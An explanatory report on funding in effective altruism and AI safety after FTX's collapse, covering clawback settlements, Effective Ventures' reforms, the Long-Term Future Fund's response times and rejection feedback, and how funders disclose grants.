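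The lawyers recovering FTX's donations concluded that the smallest ones would cost more to recover than they were worth. This gave individual researchers little reassurance, because Open Philanthropy's legal team knew of many people and organisations that had received less than $50,000 and got clawback letters, and it didn't know where the lawyers had drawn the line. Someone who had lived on a research stipend for six months might have had to hire a bankruptcy lawyer to find out whether they had to repay it.

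EV was one of the largest payers. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, its UK and US charities paid the estate a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission reports that the UK charity paid $4,246,503, so the US charity paid $22.54 million. If the examiner's $70 million includes both payments, as the dates suggest, EV paid nearly two fifths of it.

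The LTFF had received about $750,000 of FTX's money, by one outside tally. EV stated that the whole settlement came from money that FTX had given or that other donors had knowingly agreed to contribute, so the fund's ordinary donors did not pay for the return of FTX's money. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX funds in a settlement.

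### What the inquiries found and what EV changed

The UK charity reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission within eight days, and the regulator opened a formal inquiry on December 19, 2022. The charity then held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. It had set this money aside, and it asked the National Crime Agency for clearance so that handling it would not count as money laundering. The regulator closed the inquiry in May 2024, concluding that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly.

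The Charity Commission was more critical of how EV was run before the collapse. EV hadn't consistently followed or reviewed its financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. One of its trustees was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to FTX's Future Fund, and it was sometimes unclear which organisation they were acting for. The Commission found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict of interest over FTX's money or of a trustee acting against EV's interests. Its published findings don't address whether EV should have checked FTX more thoroughly before accepting the donations.

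EV also hired the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. EV kept the details private to protect confidences and its legal position, so outsiders cannot check the summary. The finding is also narrow, because people can fail to ask obvious questions about a donor without knowing that the donor is a criminal. EV acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern.

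The most alarming discovery inside EV was that in 2022 some of its projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect using EV's general funds without permission. EV had no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money, even though it housed about a dozen projects with combined budgets of more than $100 million. It also had no chief executives, so two volunteer boards made the decisions. EV later hired a chief executive for each charity, and both boards eventually turned over completely. New rules set out when a project could spend money and how much it had to keep in reserve.

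EV also began to check the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. This threshold is higher than the $20,000 a year it had announced in 2021, but the new process might still be better if staff actually follow it. EV keeps a list of people whose money it won't take, and at least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. But by 2024 EV had not returned any donation over concerns about the donor.

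The evidence for these and related changes varies.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stronger finance and legal teams | Confirmed by the Charity Commission |
| Trustees disclose possible conflicts when they join | Confirmed by the Charity Commission, which dates the rule to October 2022, before FTX failed |
| Checks on donors above $50,000 | EV's own description |
| Improved policies published for other organisations to copy | Promised by EV in December 2023, "where feasible" |
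| EV's projects become independent of it | Promised in December 2023, within about two years; EA Funds moved to CEA in July 2025 |
| Smoother handling of legally unusual grants | In August 2026 Parikh understood that EA Funds and CEA were working on it |

Breaking up EV may do more good than any of the new policies. While the projects shared a legal entity, a claim against one could threaten all of them. EV's lawyers also advised its staff to say little in public about FTX, which restricted even projects that had nothing to do with it. Separate charities don't share these risks, but each has to pay for its own lawyers and accountants, which is hard on the smallest. EV's rules also no longer bind projects that have left, so each new board can keep, tighten or drop them.

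### A fraud that nobody has found yet

EV checks donors with World-Check, a commercial database that draws mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. It can flag a donor like Delo after an indictment, but it has little information on wrongdoing that the authorities don't yet suspect.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 large donors are committing fraud, and three of those 10 have already been charged or exposed in the press. A perfect search of public records would catch those three. The other seven would pass along with the honest donors, so the chance that an approved donor is a fraudster would fall only from 1% to about 0.7%. The search is still worth doing, because it is cheap and taking money from a known fraudster would be inexcusable, but a clean result doesn't prove that a donor is honest.

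FTX would have been especially hard to catch in this way. Some accounts that funded its foundation's grants mixed customers' money with the company's own, and a charity can't see that from a bank transfer. A charity that asked whether FTX had professional advisers would have found many. The FTX Examiner counts 195 law firms, auditors, consultants and other professional firms that FTX engaged between 2017 and 2022. The examiner also describes efforts by FTX's leaders to silence credible whistleblowers through unusual settlements, which would have kept some complaints out of the public record. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's US charity after the collapse, thought detecting the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit of FTX's finances.

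Some people concluded that effective altruists could hardly have done better than the professional investors who also trusted FTX. This is a fair defence of their failure to detect the fraud, but a weaker defence of their heavy dependence on FTX. Investors usually spread their money over many companies, whereas the FTX team accounted for about $16.5 billion of the $46 billion committed to effective altruist causes, by a 2021 estimate. Most of that $16.5 billion was in assets whose price could halve within a year, so the money might have disappeared even if everyone at FTX had been honest.

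EV's most useful reforms are therefore probably the routine financial ones. A charity that keeps reserves and doesn't spend pledged money before it arrives is better protected against fraud, a market crash or a donor changing their mind, and it doesn't need to predict which will happen.

### Distance from Open Philanthropy

With the Future Fund gone, small projects depended even more on Open Philanthropy, as did the funds meant to offer them an alternative to it. Open Philanthropy had covered EA Funds' entire operations budget over the previous year. The chairs of the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund both worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel, who also sat on the board of EV's UK charity and regularly advised Parikh.

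In August 2023, EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down and that Parikh would meet a different board member. It hoped this would make applicants less reliant on one funder and more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and make the two organisations less exposed to each other's mistakes. EA Funds added that it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, but that this wasn't a strong commitment. A reader pointed out that an ordinary fund manager could still hold both jobs.

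The LTFF's funding changed less than its staffing. EA Funds expected the LTFF to raise about $120,000 a month from the public, which Open Philanthropy's temporary two-to-one match would turn into $360,000. Two thirds of that would come from Open Philanthropy, compared with about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so by this measure the LTFF would at first depend more on Open Philanthropy than it had before the separation. But under the match, Open Philanthropy's contribution depended on whether other people thought the fund deserved money.

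Other donors gave the LTFF at least $1.75 million, enough for it to use its full $3.5 million of matching money by December 21, 2023. The EA Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and EA Funds did not expect it to reach the limit. One longtime donor had complained that the two funds looked like a way for Open Philanthropy and EV to pass money to their friends, and hoped the separation would change that impression.

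### Is fast regranting repeating the mistakes of 2022?

Young (November 2026) suggested in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like that of 2022. Young asked which grants and decisions had been mistakes regardless of the fraud. The distinction is useful because the regrantors' speed did not cause FTX to fail, and a slow, careful grant from the Future Fund would have been just as open to a clawback.

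Young's main complaint was that nobody had investigated the donors. Young argued that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) should have set money aside to investigate Bankman-Fried and its own main benefactors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, however awkward that would have been. Young also invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for funding to do such work, including investigations of Lightcone Commons itself.

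The nonprofits that FTX funded could have afforded to investigate it before the collapse. EV spent more than $750,000 on the Mintz investigation and related legal work afterward, which is less than 0.4% of the $200 million or more that FTX gave to the nonprofits its lawyers later contacted. But no single charity had much reason to pay for an inquiry that would protect all the others and might offend its biggest donor. Private investigators also can't force a company to open its accounts. They might have found the silenced whistleblowers, or they might have found nothing wrong.

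Austin Chen of Manifund replied that the major errors of 2022 were things people had failed to do, not bad grants they had made. Chen also questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep its regrantors' names secret. The fund had hoped to stop people from changing their behaviour around regrantors, and Chen respected that reasoning but doubted the secrecy had worked. Young had heard that some groups of friends performed for regrantors anyway, and that at least one regrantor funded people they found attractive. These are rumours, and neither Young nor Chen named a particular harmful grant, perhaps partly because Young had warned contributors not to share private information.

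Manifund publishes the names of its regrantors. In 2025 it said that it could get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant, which is at least as fast as some of its predecessors. It described its typical grant as $5,000 to $50,000, whereas most of the money in the Future Fund's programme went out in grants of $500,000 or more. A week leaves little time to find out whether somebody is dishonest, but a hasty $20,000 grant can waste at most $20,000, unless the project itself is dangerous.

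Young and Chen also wanted somewhere to take complaints about people in AI safety. Young thought CEA's community health team had done better than a typical replacement would have, but knew that others strongly disagreed. Chen was glad the team existed but thought it focused more on effective altruism than on AI safety, and proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and publish its verdicts and reasoning. A public hearing would let applicants answer allegations, which they can't do when someone privately warns a fund. But it may also deter people from reporting problems, and Young did not know how to build a reporting system that avoided this.

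## How long do applicants wait, and how much feedback do they get?

Applicants can see a response time on a fund's website, but very little of its checks and votes. At the LTFF, most applicants heard back within about a month in 2022 and 2023, but some waited far longer, and those it rejected rarely learned why.

### Promised and actual response times

In 2023 the LTFF still told applicants on its website that they would hear within eight weeks, and typically within four. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues gave a median response time of 29 days in their report on the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023. In September 2023 Zhang said the median was about a month and the mean about two months. For the mean to be that far above the median, a minority of applicants must have waited a very long time.

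The median also understates the wait for applicants who got a full evaluation. The fund accepted 50% of fully evaluated applications but 37.4% of all applications, so about a quarter were "desk rejections", which it refused without a full evaluation. If the fund sent all of those rejections within 29 days and included them in the median, only about a third of the other applicants had heard back by then.

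Other funders' figures are hard to compare because they start the clock at different moments.

| Funder | Stated time | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2023 | Eight weeks at most, typically four | Application |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Under 60 days, or 14 on request | Application |
| Manifund, 2025 | Under a week to payment, when needed | A regrantor's recommendation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Six to eight months | Announcement of the round |
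| Astralis Foundation, 2026 | Four weeks for a first reply, eight for a decision | Application |

Habryka launched Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, partly in response to funders that took months to reply. It had planned to give away $5 million but received about 600 applications asking for roughly $150 million. Applicants in a hurry could opt into a faster track. Nnadi quotes an email that over 200 of them received on July 29, more than three weeks after applications closed. It said that the time for fast grants was over and that the main round would decide their applications. In a later exchange under *Uncommon career advice* with JJ Hepburn, the founder of the nonprofit AI Safety Support, Habryka recalled that everyone had heard back about the fast track within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the July email.

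Most of Lightspeed's rejections went out on time, but its final grants missed the August 6 target. Habryka had allowed one week for the funders to decide how much to give and which evaluators to follow, but later expected it to take three. The number of applications also led to administrative mistakes that forced evaluators to redo some of their work. One fast-track applicant was approved within a week but still hadn't received the money two months later.

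The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) warns applicants that its main rounds are slow. It also offers "speculation grants", which individual grantmakers can approve between rounds. Most people who request one hear back within a few weeks to a month. Charities then typically wait about 20 business days for the money, though vetting can add one to three months. For applicants who need money urgently, Manifund recommends two other funders, BlueDot's Rapid Grants and AISTOF.

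Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a call for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. It offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applications closed on October 23, 2026, and Astralis has promised the last applicants a decision by December 18, eight weeks later. The LTFF took about as long to decide on grants that were usually much smaller.

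EA Funds declined to give a response time for TAIF until it could commit to one, and warned that the first few months would be slower than normal. It promised figures by the end of 2026, and none seem to have appeared by early December.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose a fund gets 100 applications a month and each takes five hours to evaluate. It needs 500 evaluator hours a month but has only 400, so it decides 80 applications and 20 more are left waiting each month. After six months, 120 applications are waiting, which is six weeks of work. Someone who applies then will wait six weeks before anyone reads the application, even though the evaluators have worked all their hours.

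If the fund finds the missing 100 hours a month, the queue stops growing but still holds 120 applications. Clearing them over the next six months takes another 100 hours a month. To catch up, a fund that has been 20% short for six months therefore needs 50% more capacity than it had, for another six months. It could instead spend four hours on each application, but it would make more mistakes.

Evaluators under pressure will also tend to handle the easy applications first. That keeps the median wait low while the hard applications pile up, which would produce a gap between the median and mean waits like the LTFF's.

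The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and about four times as many in the year to March 2023. In early 2024, it had more than 100 in its pipeline, and Parikh estimated that fewer than 10% of recent applications were obvious rejections. A year or two earlier, a quarter were desk rejections. If the two figures are comparable, the average application also took more work to evaluate than before.

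More evaluators would not have eliminated all of the delay. Zhang explained that during the 2023 funding shortage, it took time to put good applications on hold or refer them elsewhere. Zhang also prioritized fundraising over quick replies. Borderline decisions took longer too, because the fund had raised its bar and was choosing between better projects.

### Running a fund in spare hours

Asya Bergal, who became chair of the LTFF in February 2021 and announced in 2023 that she would step down, accepted a fair share of the blame for the delays but thought the fund's structure was the underlying problem. Most managers worked 3 to 10 hours a week on top of a main job. They had no boss at the fund in the usual sense, so nobody could count on anyone else, including the chair, to work reliable hours or keep track of deadlines.

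Bergal's biggest change as chair, replacing application rounds with a form that was always open, had made this harder. The fund used to run three rounds a year with about 50 applications in each, so a manager with another job could plan around a few busy weeks. Now every application had its own deadline, and the deadlines fell all year round. Bergal still thought the change had been good for the fund's impact, because it brought in projects that other funders never saw.

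The chair was originally an ordinary manager who also assigned applications. By 2023 Bergal was also following up on deadlines and giving a second opinion on most applications. New managers needed much more of her time than experienced ones, and managers kept leaving to concentrate on their main jobs. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, each refusal mattered more because there was less money elsewhere, and the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager. The managers mostly stopped discussing grants. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

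According to Zhang, some of the trouble arose because Bergal was unsure whether the LTFF was a better use of her time than her job at Open Philanthropy. Reminders don't help much with that kind of doubt. A critic suggested automated deadline notices, but the fund already had them. Zhang explained that once you have ignored one deadline, it is much easier to ignore the next.

Another critic argued that a fund that misses its own published deadlines doesn't have the basics under control. Parikh, who had heard similar complaints about the funders Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, thought this was unfair. Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that a funder that takes two months is faster than about 80% of institutional funders, and that three to six months is typical. But Zhang said that from the inside it had often felt as if the basics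 were missing. Parikh and Zhang agreed that the fund should have given applicants more accurate expectations.

Parikh's comparison is a decent defence of the LTFF's speed, but it is little help to an applicant who has planned around the fund's own figure of eight weeks.

### What waiting costs applicants

Hepburn argues in *Uncommon career advice* that certainty about when an answer will come matters more than speed. If you expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85, you can plan your life, but if you expect it in 30 and get it in 35, you spend the last five days wondering whether to send another email and whether it will annoy the person who decides if you keep your job.

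AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF. Hepburn says a grant wouldn't have saved the project by then, because he had decided never to go through another application. After it closed, several people got in touch with similar stories. Some had won grants before, but found the experience so bad that they didn't apply again and gave up their work or left the field.

The best-documented case involves the EA Infrastructure Fund, the LTFF's sister fund. In October 2023 a psychotherapist asked it to pay for free therapy for people in the effective altruism movement, and said he needed an answer by November 24. A therapist can't ethically drop patients when a grant arrives, so he stopped taking new ones in advance. The fund missed that date and several later ones it had given him. At the end of January it told him it was interested in a different version of the grant, subject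 to legal review, which he took as a yes. By March, after 35 emails to three managers, he still had no decision and had lost income.

Other people pointed out that an expression of interest isn't a commitment, and that the applicant should have kept working until he had the money. But the fund accepted most of the blame. The manager assigned to the case reached a first decision only four days before the applicant's deadline. The whole fund had probably been operating for three months with staff time equal to at most a quarter of one full-time job. Parikh said he had meant his dates as aims rather than promises, and regretted not making that clear.

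It is hard to tell how common such cases are. People with bad experiences have more reason to write about them, and Hepburn heard from an unusual number of them after his announcement. Applicants who filled in EA Funds' anonymous feedback form gave average ratings of 4.67 out of 5 for the process and 4.3 for the evaluation time. But Parikh didn't know what share of applicants had filled it in, and those who gave up on the process in disgust may not have.

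In March 2024 Parikh also reported that people who had applied to EA Funds in the previous 90 days had waited a median of 20 days and a mean of 25. These figures are much lower than those for 2023, but they include recent applicants, and someone who applied last week can't have waited more than a week. A critic suggested counting only applications that are at least three months old, reporting the wait at several percentiles, and stating how many people still had no answer. Hepburn doubts that even good statistics help much, because an applicant who has waited 35 days when the median is 30 can't tell whether the reply is late. He would prefer a due date that the fund is almost certain to meet.

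Vague wording can also leave applicants unsure how long they will wait. During its merger with CEA in 2025, EA Funds said it would keep evaluating applications but wouldn't process requests sent after May 9 until at least August 1. One applicant had assumed that "process" meant only paperwork and payment, and had to ask EA Funds whether an answer by mid-August was realistic.

One commenter on the therapist's case advised applicants to save a year's living costs before relying on grants, and to request enough money to cover several unpaid months between grants. This is sensible for an individual, but if everyone did it, funders would pay for their own delays by funding larger requests, and people without savings would be the least able to apply.

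### Why rejected applicants seldom get reasons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't recommend. The LTFF at one point received so many feedback requests that it began giving feedback only when a manager particularly wanted to. The FTX Future Fund's head, Beckstead (2022), acknowledged that the fund gave no reasons in the vast majority of cases.

The Future Fund rejected more than 1,600 applications in its first open call. At 15 minutes each, explaining every rejection would take 400 hours, a month's work for the evaluators in the backlog example, and would delay decisions on other applications. Zhang wanted to give more feedback but ranked it below finding a new chair, deciding faster and having more people look at each grant.

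Funders also worry about arguments with applicants. Beckstead thought that a badly worded sentence could end up on social media or in a lawyer's letter, and that even a tiny risk per applicant adds up over thousands. Another defender of the policy guessed that about one person in a hundred would get angry and cause trouble. For the Future Fund, that would be 16 people, which would be a nuisance for a small team but not a disaster.

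Confidential references make it harder to give feedback. If a manager refuses an application because a former colleague of the applicant described serious misconduct, an honest explanation may expose the colleague. A vaguer explanation, such as doubts about the budget, leads the applicant to fix the wrong thing. Zhang once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, was talked out of sending it, and later thought that not sending it had probably been right.

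Feedback can also teach applicants to please evaluators. An applicant who hears that their theory of change was vague can rewrite that paragraph without changing the project, so the next evaluator sees a better application for the same work. Zhang accepted that the LTFF's public explanations made this easier, but thought the openness was worth it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its evaluators regularly, which makes their tastes harder to learn.

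Applicants who aren't told why they were rejected guess at the reasons. One critic of the Future Fund had heard many such guesses, most of them very cynical. Hepburn gives an example of how an unexplained rejection can also mislead other potential applicants. A fund rejects a project because it hopes somebody will propose a better version. Someone else starts planning one, then learns of the rejection, wrongly concludes that funders don't want this kind of work, and drops the idea.

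Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-to-one calls with professionals to interest them in AI safety, closed in 2025. It had applied to all the major funders of such work and several minor ones. With little money left and "little to no feedback", it decided to shut down rather than guess at what funders might prefer. Any good reasons the funders had for refusing would have been most useful to Arkose itself.

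When funders don't explain rejections, applicants also can't correct evaluators' mistakes. One applicant to the EA Infrastructure Fund eventually persuaded it to explain a rejection. By the applicant's account, the fund wrongly said that the organisation's accounts were closed, when the application linked to public ones, and that the proposal hadn't changed since the last rejection, when that rejection was for a completely different project.

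Zhang advised rejected applicants not to treat the LTFF's verdict as very reliable, and to carry on if they still believed in the project. That is probably good advice, since such decisions are noisy. But it matters a lot whether the fund thought a project was bad or just ran out of money, and in 2023 it was rejecting projects for both reasons.

### Cheaper ways to explain a refusal

TripleByte, a company that interviewed programmers for other employers, gave feedback to every candidate. A former employee explained in the 2022 discussion of the Future Fund that interviewers ticked boxes, and each box added a prewritten paragraph to the email. This took about 30 seconds per person, so 1,600 emails would take about 13 hours. A lawyer could check all the paragraphs once. In this person's experience, the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity was much overblown.

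The method would suit routine reasons for refusing a grant, such as a missing budget or a project outside the fund's scope. It would work less well for doubts about whether an idea makes sense, which differ every time.

Kristoffersson proposes that funders score each application on several separate dimensions and publish statistics on the scores. Applicants would learn, for example, whether most projects fail because of the team or the plan, and could perhaps ask for some of their own scores. Kristoffersson accepts that people would aim at the criteria, but argues that this makes projects better if the criteria track value. That holds when a low score leads an applicant to find a good mentor, but not when it only teaches them to describe their current mentor more favorably.

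The LTFF couldn't have run such a scheme with its single score, because a low score might mean a weak applicant or a weak idea. But it could have told applicants whether they would have met its old funding bar. A note saying "We would have funded this last year" takes less than a minute to write and reveals nothing confidential.

### Fixed rounds or an open form

Hepburn would run a fund in rounds, with applications and donations closing on the same day and everyone getting an answer by a fixed date. The fund would then know its budget and could compare all the applicants, without holding back money for better projects that might arrive later. Applicants who tend to procrastinate would also have a deadline. In 2023, someone at the LTFF suggested that it should go back to rounds if it couldn't soon hire more full-time staff, particularly a full-time chair.

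Habryka replied that a good share of the LTFF's most valuable grants had needed very quick decisions. Applications also vary enormously in how long they take to assess. When a fund assesses them in rounds, the easy ones wait unnecessarily, and the fund may have to reject a promising but difficult one because time has run out. Hepburn thought that separate funds should serve these different needs, because a fund that uses one form for everybody can't give applicants a useful decision date.

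The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs both slow rounds and speculation grants. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, TAIF will follow the LTFF's approach of keeping applications always open, so it will depend on its staff to keep the queue short.

Good administration also costs money. Lightspeed paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used about eight months of staff time to distribute around $10 million. Habryka thought running it again would cost about $500,000 a year, or about 5% of what the first round gave away. That seems cheap if it prevents several hundred people from putting their plans on hold.

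### Full-time or part-time evaluators?

TAIF has chosen to rely on full-time staff. Lowe Lundin heads the fund, and it has been hiring an associate who will spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. EA Funds is recruiting someone to run operations for all its funds.

Parikh doubts that this addresses the main problem. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, he argued that "evaluator hours" are not the largest bottleneck to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field lacks the ability to notice important things that others underrate and then act on them. In his view, people who do safety work themselves are better at this, partly because full-time grantmakers have made commitments to the community that are awkward to abandon when the facts change.

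Manifund makes a related argument in *Regranting in 2026*. One person can know only so many people and subjects, so the first $100,000 that a well-connected researcher gives away will often do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Giving budgets to 20 more people, and topping up the ones who choose well, is also easier than hiring, training and managing 20 more staff.

A former LTFF manager drew the opposite lesson from working there, and thought the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise, from a wider pool. Part-time managers had very little time, training or support, but a fair amount of power over applicants. This person had also become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Bergal wasn't convinced that people doing good safety work should spend their time on a fund at all, which made it hard for her to recruit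 them. Higher pay might not have helped much, since EA Funds already offered about $60 an hour and most managers thought their main jobs mattered more.

The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Parikh and Manifund worry about funding the wrong projects, whereas Hepburn and the therapist were hurt by late answers, which even excellent judgement doesn't prevent. One full-time evaluator working 35 hours a week supplies as many hours as seven people working five hours each, without the need for coordination.

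As a compromise, full-time staff could run the queue, keep applicants informed and decide the simple cases, while practitioners advise on the difficult ones. Parikh's role as an adviser to TAIF is a small step towards this. But full-time generalists will need specialists most often for the hard applications, which were probably the ones that waited longest at the LTFF. If the specialists are as busy as the LTFF's managers were, those applications will still have to wait for their advice.

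## What do funders publish about their grants, and what do they keep private?

Funders rarely explain rejections, but most publish something about the grants they make. If the software engineer gets the $40,000 stipend, a donor might later find two pages about the decision, a single line, or nothing, depending on the funder.

| Form of disclosure | What a donor could learn about the engineer's grant |
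|---|---|
| Reasoned write-up | Who the engineer is, what the money is for, why a manager supported the grant and what worried them |
| Database entry | The engineer's name, the amount and a one-sentence description |
| Aggregate report | That the fund gave, for example, $900,000 to 24 individual researchers that quarter |
| Report sent only to donors | Possibly as much as in a write-up, but only for people who have given, or might give, a large sum |
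| Anonymous grant | An amount and a vague description, or nothing |

The LTFF started near the top of this table and drifted down it as it grew.

### The April 2019 write-ups

EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants totaling $875,150, with an explanation for each. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote its explanation, and the length depended on how much time that manager had. Helen Toner wrote two sentences about a $17,900 careers workshop. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, partly because Zhu learned a lot about AI safety every time they talked. Donors can't check a reason like that, but Zhu also mentioned having co-founded a company with one of the three and named the institute whose researchers would assess their work.

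Oliver Habryka wrote 14 of the explanations, and his were far longer. He thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, so he tried to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even when others would have been easier to defend in public.

One of Habryka's grants was $30,000 for Alex Turner, a PhD student working on "impact measures", which are meant to keep an AI system from changing its surroundings more than it needs to. Habryka wrote that he thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment. He supported Turner because he admired how Turner worked and because other researchers he trusted were more hopeful about the topic. Without their endorsement, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

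Habryka was least sure about the $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety before starting a PhD. He had heard good things but hadn't had time to look into them in detail. He accepted this because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

The managers also listed two recommended grants that CEA, which had to approve the fund's payments, did not make. One was $20,000 for work on preventing burnout. The first version of the grant didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA considered a revised version outside the fund's historical scope. The other was $28,000 to give young competitors at two mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that teaches scientific thinking. Habryka admitted that he didn't know the organiser and had no strong endorsement of the team. Private donors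 paid for both projects.

Readers debated these write-ups on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One found them more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its openness, but complained that Habryka now had to defend all 14 against quibbling, uncharitable and sometimes rude comments. Another feared that harsh attacks on every decision would make good managers harder to recruit and keep. A third suggested paying a manager to answer questions, since the arrangement relied on someone caring enough to do it unpaid.

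Habryka doubted that pay would make much difference. He said he was quite happy with the reception overall, and wanted people to feel free to share their gut reactions as long as they didn't present them as verdicts. So although the hostility may have put off other managers, it didn't silence Habryka, who faced most of it.

### Why the write-ups shrank

Two years later, the managers were still explaining their reasoning in detail. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report covered 27 grants worth $1,650,795. In it, Adam Gleave wrote about being very happy to pay $50 for an additional hour of work by a typical junior AI safety researcher and slightly in favour of paying $100, but leaning against paying $200. A student who wanted money to hire a cleaner or buy a better desk could use those figures to guess whether it was worth applying.

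Detailed grant reports take time to write, and fund managers had less and less time per grant. The EA Infrastructure Fund was the first to cut back. Max Daniel and colleagues gave less detail on its 42 grants from May to August 2021 than on those in the previous round, because writing reports took time away from making grants.

EA Funds then switched its main form of reporting to a searchable list of all its public grants, which Caleb Parikh announced in October 2022. Each entry gave the fund, the recipient, the amount and a short summary. In *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022), Parikh called the old reports "excellent" but said they took up too much of the managers' time and came out too slowly. He preferred managers to spend their limited hours evaluating applications.

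The LTFF paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. If writing up each grant took two hours, the fund's managers would have needed 654 hours, or more than two years for someone working six hours a week. Hiring a writer wouldn't have saved them this work, because only the managers knew why they had voted as they did. Publishing their working notes would have been quicker, but the notes contained things people had told them in confidence.

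A database is also easier to analyse than essays. By 2025, EA Funds' *Grants Database* covered 1,591 grants from its four funds, and anyone could download the list. But missing entries can make an analysis wrong. Someone who studied the figures in late 2023 concluded that the Global Health and Development Fund had missed out on the growth of 2022 and had made no grants in 2023. EA Funds later corrected the fund's totals from $4.8 million to $11 million for 2022, and from zero to $3.4 million for 2023. A commenter on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* asked why the 2022 figure had taken a year to fix, and why the website hadn't warned readers that it was incomplete.

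Even a complete entry leaves out the most useful part of the 2019 reports, which is the grant manager's opinion of the research. The manager who recommended Turner's grant was sceptical of the research, but the one-line description does not show this. It reads "Building towards a 'Limited Agent Foundations' thesis on mild optimization and corrigibility".

The LTFF kept explaining itself in other ways, such as the invented applications it published in 2023 and 2024. These protect applicants and show roughly how the managers think, but nobody can use them to check a real decision. Linchuan Zhang also discussed some real work in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024). Zhang counted research on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding readable concepts inside an AI model, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. Zhang believed Anthropic had since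 hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported to do this research, but admitted to not being an expert in the field.

### Who could ask for an anonymous grant

The LTFF made anonymous grants before it had a formal policy on them. Its May 2021 report included two, for $33,000 and $41,869, together about 4.5% of the money. The larger was for a PhD student. The write-up withheld the student's name but gave the university, the supervisor and planned purchases such as meal replacements and a cleaning service. Anyone who knew that research group could probably have worked out who the student was. Bergal later acknowledged that the fund's anonymous reports were still more detailed than people would like.

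In November 2021 abergal and Jonas_ made public reports optional for everyone who applied to EA Funds. Refusing one would very rarely affect an individual's or a new organisation's chance of a grant, and the fund promised to contact anyone for whom it would make a substantial difference. Refusing might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances. Established organisations could also have a public report that didn't mention particular people.

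Bergal said several people had told the LTFF they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some worried about future employers, and others might not want everyone to know they needed money for mental health support. Bergal hoped to make the fund a default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought reaching more of them was worth the loss of openness.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees with grants totaling $1.41 million asked for no public report, according to Bergal and colleagues. They received about 16% of the fund's grants and 12% of its money. Their grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $39,000 for the rest, so most were probably for individuals or small projects, though there could have been a large one among them.

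### Did the policy protect donors?

The one safeguard the announcement offered donors was that EA Funds might ask to forward an application to private donors or other large funders if it felt uncomfortable making the grant privately with its own money. In April 2022 Parikh described a stronger safeguard, telling a worried donor that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that ordinary donors didn't fund projects they could see little or nothing of.

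This is hard to reconcile with the later figures. Bergal and colleagues counted the 52 as the LTFF's own grantees and separately reported referring only two grants, worth $501,000, to other funders. Private donors may have paid for the 52 in some other way, but the managers mentioned no such arrangement. More likely, the fund referred a few awkward cases and paid for most private grants itself.

A critic suggested letting people donate only to publicly reported grants. EA Funds replied that this would probably change nothing, because few grants were private and a small share of its donors supplied most of its money. The managers could use the small donors' money for public grants and the large donors' money for private ones. Private grants received 12% of the money, so the donors of the other 88% could all have insisted on public grants without changing any decisions. The option would therefore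 have been symbolic, but also very easy to offer.

Another reader proposed publishing totals by type of grant, such as $100,000 last quarter for individuals' mental health. Donors could then judge such grants without learning who received them. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even the broadest categories, though she guessed most would agree to be included.

In a broader defence, Parikh argued that EA Funds suited people who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement, and that optimising the service for grantees might make it worse for donors. A reader pointed out that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, was recommending such funds to "most people", few of whom could judge individual managers. Zhang conceded that there seemed to be a mismatch. The objection is strong, because donors who find the fund on a list of recommended charities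 have much less reason to trust its managers with secrets than donors who have met them.

### What secrecy can hide

Some applicants have good reasons to want privacy. Someone testing whether a language model could help make a biological weapon may not want to advertise the project, and a researcher planning to leave an AI company may not want the employer to find out. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten left a few projects off its list of grant winners because it didn't have permission to reveal that they existed, but it promised to mention them once they became public.

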